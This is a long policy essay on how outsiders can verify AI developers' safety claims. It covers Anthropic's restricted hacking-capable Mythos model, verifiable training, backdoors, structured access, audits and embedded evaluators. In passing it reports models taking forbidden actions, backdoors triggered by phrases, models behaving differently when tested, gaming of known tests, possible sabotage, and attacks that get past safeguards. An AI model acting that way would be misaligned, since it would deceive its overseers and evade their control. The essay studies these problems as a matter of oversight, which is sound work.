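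Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published *cryptographic hashes*, short codes computed from its private descriptions of them. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the description was written by April.

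In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks, had not required it to withhold the model. It withheld the model because of its hacking ability. It judged the catastrophic risks low, even for biological weapons, which a company trying only to frighten people would hardly have done. It also reported rare cases in which its models took forbidden actions, and mistakes in its own testing that it had noticed late. A company trying only to impress people with its caution might have left those mistakes out.

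Sam Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to building a bomb, threatening to drop it on people and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. The comparison was wrong about the money, at least at first, because Anthropic was giving away credits worth $100 million. Altman also runs a competitor that had itself withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous. But neither fact refutes his main point, that a frightening product attracts customers.

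### Did outsiders confirm the danger?

Outsiders could test Anthropic's claims about Mythos far more directly than anyone had tested OpenAI's fears about GPT-2. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, described one such test in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and judged the other three to be false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

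He added that he could speak only about curl, which is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had led to two to three hundred fixes to it in the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos was looking for whatever they had missed.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap open-weight models could reproduce much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But the models had received detailed help, including hints about what to look for and which parts of the code to examine, and knowing where to look is often the hard part of finding a flaw.

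Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a harder test. The company gave five other models whole files and asked each model eight times to find the vulnerability. None produced a completely correct finding for the OpenBSD flaw. The closest, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus, identified the right function every time but presented it as the main problem only once. Both companies sell security tools, so each had a commercial interest in how people judged Mythos.

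The best evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had early access to Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Neither network had active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-protected one.

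A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also risen well above AISI's earlier trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. So the danger was real, at least for weakly defended systems, but by May Anthropic was not the only company with a model that could pose it.

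These tests rule out the simplest version of the marketing charge, that Anthropic invented the danger, but they don't show why it withheld the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI's job was to assess the model's abilities, not Anthropic's motives.

### A shortage of computing power

Some sceptics attributed the restriction to limited computing capacity rather than safety. Days before the announcement, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. Anthropic also wrote, in a draft post it accidentally made public and The Information quoted, that Mythos was "very expensive" to serve and would have to become much more efficient before any general release. According to Lee's *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic nevertheless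 maintained that only safety had motivated the restriction.

The draft makes "only" hard to believe, because in it Anthropic named cost as a reason to wait. It also lowers the estimate of how much revenue Anthropic could have given up, since the company couldn't lose sales it lacked the computers to serve. Customers could still buy its other models, and PBS reported that Anthropic put Opus 4.7 on general sale that same month. The $100 million in credits was also a small sacrifice, equal to about two days of sales at the annual rate of $19 billion that Anthropic had reached by the end of February.

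But a shortage of computers did not force Anthropic to withhold Mythos. It could have offered the model to everyone at a high price or with strict limits, as it did with Mythos's successor. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* also quotes a warning in the leaked material that models would soon exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. This shows that Anthropic was already planning to warn about hacking, though the company wrote it for publication, so it does not reveal private beliefs as the OpenAI emails do.

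### The later release with safeguards

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations would join the project. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It wrote that a general release would need robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet produced.

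One week later Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and said its new safeguards were robust enough. Separate AI systems screened for requests involving hacking, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards without finding one, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic may have finished the work that week, but the two statements are hard to reconcile, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the company had changed its standard to suit the launch date.

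Computing power was still scarce. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, planned to charge separately for it afterwards, and promised to restore it to subscriptions when capacity allowed. The analyst Ben Thompson, who had been impressed by Fable, accepted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the cautious roll-out of Mythos had been justified. He also noted that someone had apparently got around the safeguards soon after the release, which led to the government's intervention that June.

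### How much confirmation of the danger reveals

Outside tests distinguish true warnings from false ones better than they distinguish sincere developers from those seeking publicity. Suppose testers confirm the danger 80% of the time when a developer withholds a model out of concern for safety, but only 40% of the time when a publicity-seeker exaggerates freely. Confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the estimated probability that the developer is sincere from 50% to 67%.

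A publicity-seeking developer that expects good testing will wait until it has a dangerous model to announce, because a warning that testers refuted would embarrass it. If testers confirm its warnings 75% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.07, and the estimated probability that the developer is sincere rises to about 52%. Better testing makes warnings more reliable but makes a confirmed warning weaker evidence of the developer's motives.

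Failing to confirm a danger also doesn't settle whether the developer was sincere. GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, but OpenAI had said from the start that it was unsure, and an honest developer that acts on uncertain risks will often be wrong. As the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos*, OpenAI was taking a general precaution, while Anthropic had identified a specific danger. For the early Claude, the feared harm was a race between companies, which no laboratory test could have confirmed.

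The best evidence about Anthropic's motives comes from the June launch. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but offered Mythos 5, the same model at the same price with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. A shortage of computers can't explain the difference, because both versions need the same computers. A desire for publicity is a poor explanation, since anyone could buy Fable and see how capable the model was. The safeguards also annoyed paying customers by blocking some harmless requests, as Anthropic admitted.

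Anthropic was evidently willing to lose some business to make misuse harder. It may have wanted to protect the people hackers would attack, or to protect itself from lawsuits, regulators and the embarrassment of a major attack using its model. Confirming that the model is dangerous cannot show which motive it had, because the danger gives a company both reasons to be careful.

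## What outsiders can check with published weights and with controlled access

Critics who demand openness want evidence of a developer's motives, but they also want to check its claims. A company that releases its weights only to hurt a rival still gives researchers a model to test. If they can confirm what the company says about the model, the company's reasons for releasing it matter less.

Supporters of openness often borrow an argument from open-source software, that if enough people read the code, somebody will notice every flaw. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on this argument and concluded that it doesn't apply to language models, even when a developer publishes the weights, training data and code.

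### Matching a model to its data and code

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and then convert it into the program that computers run. To check that a program came from its published code, anyone can repeat the conversion under controlled conditions and compare the two programs bit by bit. If they match, a reviewer who finds nothing malicious in the code has good reason to trust the program.

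Nobody can yet verify that a leading language model was trained on the data its developer published. A developer could train on secret data, publish a cleaner dataset alongside the weights, and claim that the weights came from it. To expose this, a sceptic would have to repeat the training, which few organisations can afford, and even a repetition on the real training data would almost certainly produce different weights.

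Rounding can make a retrained model differ from the published one. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. But if it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different chips split them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training gave different results on three types of Nvidia chip even with the same software and random seed. A sceptic who finds a difference therefore can't tell whether rounding or fraud caused it.

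Outsiders can read all the published material and still miss a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A few poisoned documents in the training data can create one, and training sets are far too large to read closely. Nor can anyone reliably predict a model's behaviour by looking at its weights. Zingg and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a developer could plant a backdoor that nobody could detect even with full access to the model. Even if someone does find the poisoned documents, they may not prove bad faith, because the developer can reply that it collected them unknowingly from the internet, where anyone might have planted them.

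A developer can also call its data open but leave gaps in it. Some developers publish a list of web addresses, but the pages may later change or disappear. Others train partly on text from another company's closed model, and that text can pass the closed model's traits to the new one.

Zingg and colleagues compare what users must take on trust from a developer that may be dishonest. Their "fully transparent" models are roughly the fully open models described earlier, except that a small part of the data may be missing.

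| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must take on trust | Everything about the training, and that the service runs the advertised model | That the published data and code produced the weights, and that the data contain no hidden backdoor | In principle little; in practice, that enough people reviewed the code and that the building tools are sound |
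| What users can check | The model's answers and its benchmark scores | Also the code, the data and the model's internals, and parts of the training approximately | The code itself, and whether it produces the program |
| What a dishonest developer must do | Keep the model's behaviour looking normal and pass any required tests | Also hide the flaw from people who inspect the data, code and weights | Make malicious code look harmless to reviewers, or hide it in the building tools |

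Flaws in a language model are harder to repair too, because further training may only hide them, whereas a programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines. Openness can also help attackers find weaknesses. For example, they can search the published data for languages in which the model had little safety training, then write their requests in those languages.

The review makes a strong case that publication can't yet prove how a developer trained a leading model. But the table shows that a dishonest developer that publishes everything has more to hide, and from more people. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this deters much cheating while the chance of detection is low, though they don't measure the effect. Published data can still settle narrower questions, such as whether the training set contained the answers to a benchmark.

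### Proving how a developer trained a model

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) was an early attempt to solve the matching problem. In its scheme, the trainer saves the weights at intervals, and a verifier repeats the training for some of those intervals. Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical, and later researchers showed that a cheat can exploit this tolerance to forge a proof. Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem but are extremely slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite one system that took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 examples for a small image-recognition model.

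Srivastava and colleagues developed a form of *verifiable training* that makes the results match exactly. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded borderline values so that an auditor with a different chip can round them the same way. The two sides then compare hashes of their weights. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the midpoint of the run, then from the midpoint of the half where the two first diverged, and so on. For a run of 80,000 steps with a hash for each, about 17 comparisons identify the step where the two first diverged, and a judge needs to repeat only that step. A trainer that refuses to supply a hash in time fails the audit. The researchers made this work for models of up to 117 million parameters.

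In September 2026 the company Gensyn extended the idea to a model with 1.6 billion parameters. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that forces every chip to add numbers in the same order. Training with this software was about five times slower than with standard software. Gensyn published the training data, the code, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result.

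One computer could not feasibly replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to divide the work. The volunteers would need to replay most of the run, because checking a random 1% of the steps would give them only a 1% chance of catching a developer that had tampered with a single step, and slightly under 10% if it had tampered with ten. A complete audit would show that the developer used the data it declared, but those data could still contain a backdoor. The auditors also depend on proprietary software from Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in selling this kind of technology.

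*Attested training* relies on the hardware instead. The developer runs the training inside a protected area of the chip that even the computer's owner can't alter. The chip hashes the code the developer loads and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer has certified. The training code adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. Users can compare this signed report with the published files. They no longer have to trust the developer about the training, but they do have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences against tampering.

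So far, researchers have shown this to be practical only for small models and for fine-tuning, though the hardware is improving. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that the protected mode on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several GPUs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described systems that encrypt the links between GPUs and let a remote user verify the whole system. Developers train leading models on hundreds or thousands of such chips, which is still far beyond the scale researchers have demonstrated.

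Zingg and colleagues point out that attested training gives the public full assurance only if the developer publishes the data, code and weights, because otherwise people have nothing to compare with the attestation report. But an auditor who sees those files in confidence could make the same comparison. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes something similar for customers who pay a company to fine-tune its closed model. The company records evidence as it works, and a protected processor later recomputes samples on request, so the customer can check the work without receiving the weights.

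### What published weights are good for

Weights are much more useful for studying what a model does than for establishing where it came from. Someone who downloads them knows that the model they test is the one they will use. A customer of a closed service can run the same tests, but the company could substitute a cheaper model the next day.

Critics, rivals and foreign governments can also test the weights by any method and publish embarrassing results without the developer's permission. Other people can repeat the test years later on exactly the same model, even if the developer has gone bankrupt. Users of closed models can lose access, as Anthropic's customers did when export controls took Fable 5 offline.

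Access to weights matters most for *interpretability*, the study of how a model works internally. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined 66 papers on AI safety. Of the 25 on interpretability, 14 used models belonging to the researchers' own organisations and nine used openly available ones. None relied solely on a developer's *API*, the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model. Academics wrote 18 of the 66 papers, of which ten used open models and only one used internal access.

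Research on open models also helps people understand closed ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Developers of closed models can study such attacks and strengthen their safeguards.

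In 2023 researchers told Bucknall and Trager that open models were too weak to show some of the behaviour they wanted to study. That is less of a problem now that the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, but few universities can afford to run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Published weights also reveal nothing about stronger models that a company uses internally. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between employees' access and everyone else's may grow.

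### How structured access works

*Structured access* means letting outsiders use or study a model under set conditions without giving them a copy of the model file. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

Publishing only part of the file doesn't achieve this. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code it needed to produce text, because they worried it would give offensive answers. Anyone who found substitute code online could use the chatbot without restriction, so the omission stopped only the users who respected it.

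Under structured access, the model usually stays on servers run by the developer or another host. The host decides whom to admit. It may check applicants' identities or offer trusted groups more than the public gets, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The host also sets terms of use. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way, it allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, prohibited spam, and considered social media posts case by case.

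Under controlled access, every request passes through the host's system, so the host can still monitor users, block them and withdraw the model, powers that a developer gives up by publishing weights. The host also has to stop users from escaping these controls by copying or altering the model. Limiting the number of requests helps, because someone could otherwise collect enough answers to train an imitation.

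Researchers can still study the inside of the model. Shevlane suggests they could upload an analysis program, and the host would run it on the model and send back the results. They could also fine-tune the model remotely, with the host vetting each proposed change. Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which researchers practise on a mock model and dataset, then submit their finished tests to run on the real ones.

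Outsiders' access can vary widely in depth. The levels below combine the categories of Casper and colleagues with those in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with safeguards switched off or the model's written reasoning visible |
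| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word, and perhaps fine-tune the model |
| White-box | Inspect and alter all the model's internals, and test its safety filters separately |
| Outside-the-box | Read about how the developer built and tested the model, including its data, code and internal results |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any other kind of access. Researchers can have white-box access without a copy of the weights by running their analyses through the host's system or at its offices.

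### Why queries alone are not enough

Most outside evaluators of closed models have had only black-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too weak for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so they have to guess which ones matter. Their tests can reveal flaws but can't rule them out. Backdoors are especially easy to miss because they stay inactive until someone uses the right trigger.

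An auditor who sees only answers also can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is catching its dangerous replies, which would get through if the filter failed. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. Structured access is particularly vulnerable to this because the host can usually see what the auditors ask.

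With white-box access, auditors can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the answer, which lets them search much more efficiently for requests that produce harmful answers. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether it still has dangerous abilities that its refusals hide. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only compare examples, but one with access to the model's internals can try to work out from them whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the auditor can't, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers in this way. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are still imperfect.

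Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look for problems. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, auditors can test for that group's biases. The developer's internal test results let auditors avoid repeating tests and see how the developer responded to bad results. That response is more direct evidence of the developer's sincerity than any test of the model.

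*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, because such access shows how the system behaves and carries less risk of leaks. Reading documents or inspecting internals is a poor substitute for testing the system. Casper and colleagues think auditors need more than queries, but they do not suggest doing without them, so the two positions are compatible.

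### What researchers asked for and what they have received

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven, all of them academics, said that a lack of suitable access could decide whether a project went ahead. Eight complained that companies disclosed too little about their models to support firm conclusions. In one published paper, the author tried to explain a model's behaviour by its training on human ratings, but later learned that the model had probably never been trained that way.

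Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a special API for trusted researchers. It would let them fine-tune models and see the probabilities behind each answer, and would keep old versions available so that others could repeat their experiments. It would also offer families of related models that differ only in size or training, and provide more information about how the company had made them.

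By January 2026 some evaluators had gained some of this. Charnock and colleagues found that some companies now showed evaluators a model's written reasoning or gave them more time. OpenAI had also told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Most outside evaluators still had no access to models' internals.

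Evaluators were often short of time too. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, they should normally have at least 20 business days. Anthropic gave AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators can find obvious flaws in a week, but they usually can't design new tests or investigate odd results. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three standard packages, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

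Companies have real reasons for caution, because evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and staff have to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of what each evaluator does could control most of these risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise recommends access that expires after a set time. Casper and colleagues note that nuclear plants already admit outside inspectors, and that AI companies face a similar risk of leaks whenever an employee moves to a competitor.

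### Comparing published weights with controlled access

| | Published weights | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Anyone can remove the safeguards, out of the developer's sight | Lower, because the host can monitor and block users, though secrets may leak |
| Depth of inspection | All the model's internals, but data and internal test results only if the developer publishes them too | Anything from queries to full internals and confidential records, as the host allows |
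| Independence | Anyone can test the model and publish the results | The host decides who may look, at what and for how long, unless somebody else sets the rules |
| Reversibility | None | The host can withdraw access, including from its critics |

Published weights give outsiders more independence from the developer, but controlled access is better for limiting harm. Neither always allows deeper inspection than the other. An auditor inside a closed company could read its training records and failed safety tests, while someone who downloads an open-weight model may never learn whether its maker ran such tests. But the auditor sees only what the company agrees to show, and most auditors have been shown far less than those records and tests.

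A developer that controls access to its model can withdraw that access if it discovers a danger, but it can also do so to silence an awkward researcher. A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is can start with controlled access and publish the weights once outsiders have tested the model. Özcan and colleagues recommend a tiered system like this, in which a developer opens a model further only after showing that it is safe to do so.

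Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He replies that publishing a model lets each user use it freely but gives them no say in how others use it. He adds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead of the companies. In practice, the companies have mostly set these rules.

### When the developer picks its own inspectors

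A company can admit friendly inspectors and advertise their approval, so a clean report may be weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and inspectors never report a flaw that isn't there. A strict inspector would find a real flaw 80% of the time and a lenient one 20% of the time. A clean report from the strict inspector raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 83%, but one from the lenient inspector raises it only to 56%. If outsiders don't know which kind the company chose, they should suspect the lenient kind.

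Outsiders can often judge how far to trust an inspection if the inspectors disclose how they worked. Casper and colleagues think nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing its methods and what access the auditors had. A clean report from a known critic who spent a month studying the model's internals means more than one from a consultant who spent three days sending it questions. If a company admits several inspectors with different methods and sources of income, they are also less likely to all be lenient.

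A better remedy is to let someone other than the developer choose who gets access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an access programme with an independent intermediary. Shevlane similarly suggests a central organisation that would host many companies' models and decide who could use them. Zingg and colleagues add that outsiders could make unannounced checks to confirm that a company is still serving the model it submitted for inspection.

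A company that rejects such an arrangement can't justify its refusal by the danger of publication, since the weights would never leave a secure system. It could still object that a particular test would expose a trade secret or let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues propose letting a company raise such objections to specific requests and have them adjudicated, so that it could protect a real secret without choosing who inspects everything else.

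## Audits, embedded evaluators and legal duties

A developer that has misled the public has more to lose from an outside audit than one that has told the truth, and an audit doesn't require giving anyone dangerous files. Agreeing to an audit can therefore be evidence of sincerity, provided the auditors can find and report problems.

### Commitments that cost the insincere more

Suppose a developer is considering whether to invite auditors to compare its safety claims with its conduct. It would lose 1 unit of value in staff time by hosting them, and another 20 in trust if there were a published report that its claims were misleading. Even sincere developers make careless claims, so suppose 10% of sincere developers and 60% of insincere ones have made a misleading claim that auditors could find. Thorough auditors find it 80% of the time. All these figures are illustrative.

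The audit's expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 2.6 for the sincere developer and 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 10.6 for the insincere one. If agreeing to the audit brings a reward of 8, only the sincere developer agrees. Weaker audits give different results.

| Kind of audit | Cost to a sincere developer | Cost to an insincere developer | Who agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, with a published report | 2.6 | 10.6 | Only the sincere |
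| Auditors find only 20% of problems | 1.4 | 3.4 | Both |
| The developer can veto a bad report | 1 | 1 | Both |
| A bad report costs the developer only 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Both |

Releasing a dangerous model doesn't show that a developer is sincere if competition makes every company care equally about money. A thorough audit can still test sincerity, because developers with more to hide have more to lose from it. But any of the weaknesses in the table makes the audit attractive to insincere developers too, and the public may not notice, since the company can announce an "independent audit" either way.

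An honest company could also make some other commitments easily and without putting anyone at risk. For example, it could publish its danger thresholds before it tests a model, or release former employees from agreements not to criticise it.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage called the search for such commitments urgent, arguing that companies and countries that can't tell whether their rivals are being careful will cut corners to keep up. By "benign" he means not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be highly confident that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or through poor security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning to harm anyone. They should also be able to see well in advance if its plans change. This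 standard requires more than sincerity, because a well-meaning developer with careless security would fail it.

The evidence that would reassure outsiders may also expose trade secrets or help attackers. Brundage points out that arms control faced the same problem, but rival governments still agreed to inspections of each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without revealing their owners' secrets. For AI, he suggests neutral auditors who confirm a claim without sharing all the evidence, and laws that require every company to make certain disclosures, so that none is disadvantaged by going first.

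Brundage also proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, such as an employee who knows that a laboratory showed its auditors a carefully chosen model. America's financial regulator already pays such rewards for reports of fraud. A company with nothing to expose would lose little by supporting the scheme. But Brundage warns that a badly designed scheme could encourage people to leak sensitive technology or to create the misconduct they report.

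### How an audit works and where it can fail

An AI safety audit usually starts from a claim, such as a company's conclusion that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The auditors and the company agree on which models, records and employees the auditors may examine. The auditors then run tests, read documents, interview staff and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The company normally reads the auditors' draft before it is published, and can influence the outcome at every stage of the audit.

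Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier AI companies, though it accepts a large amount of free access to their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies' goodwill because it can't study their internal models without their permission.

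A company can also keep auditors from finding problems by limiting what they examine. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model may do damage while only the company's own staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors that use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

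Four companies took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. Each could withdraw partway through, and each approved what METR disclosed about it. If companies withdraw when they expect bad findings, the published findings will be too favourable on average.

Auditors with deep access can become targets for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public AI models and ran up charges on it. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A company may therefore have a good reason to limit what auditors can copy, though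 the same limits can hide a problem.

A company's power over the report matters as much as its power over the investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company with a veto can allow favourable reviews and block the rest, so readers should give a favourable review less weight than they would if the company had no veto.

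Redactions do less damage when auditors can describe them. In a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) assessed each of the report's five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it suggested a more accurate label for the fifth, which Anthropic had made for public safety. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk.

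Finally, someone has to act on a bad finding. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see what had changed. Embarrassment evidently had some effect, but METR had no power to make Anthropic revise the report, let alone stop using a model.

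### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access similar to its staff's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company admit a team of embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

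Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun with a team from METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. OpenAI had also acknowledged a commercial reason for withholding information about GPT-4.

Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and METR took no payment. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's publications. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance,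 such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

On 5 November, METR published its first results from this deeper access, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

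The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its work considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

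Anthropic's public wording was defensible because its best estimate was below two, but it left readers more certain than the company was. Nobody could have discovered this by downloading a Claude model's weights. The difference is small evidence against Anthropic's candour, though the company's willingness to let METR publish it is evidence in its favour.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

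Readers had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also describes a right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR had started work in August, so older terms may have applied. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. A company would want to do that whether it was worried about a reckless race or protecting its lead.

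METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and was not allowed to discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who saw it might have reached different conclusions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these teams would work inside the company and study how it trains and monitors its models.

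METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's arrangement looked more like contract work than assessment.

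Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out different terms from those Anthropic announced for METR.

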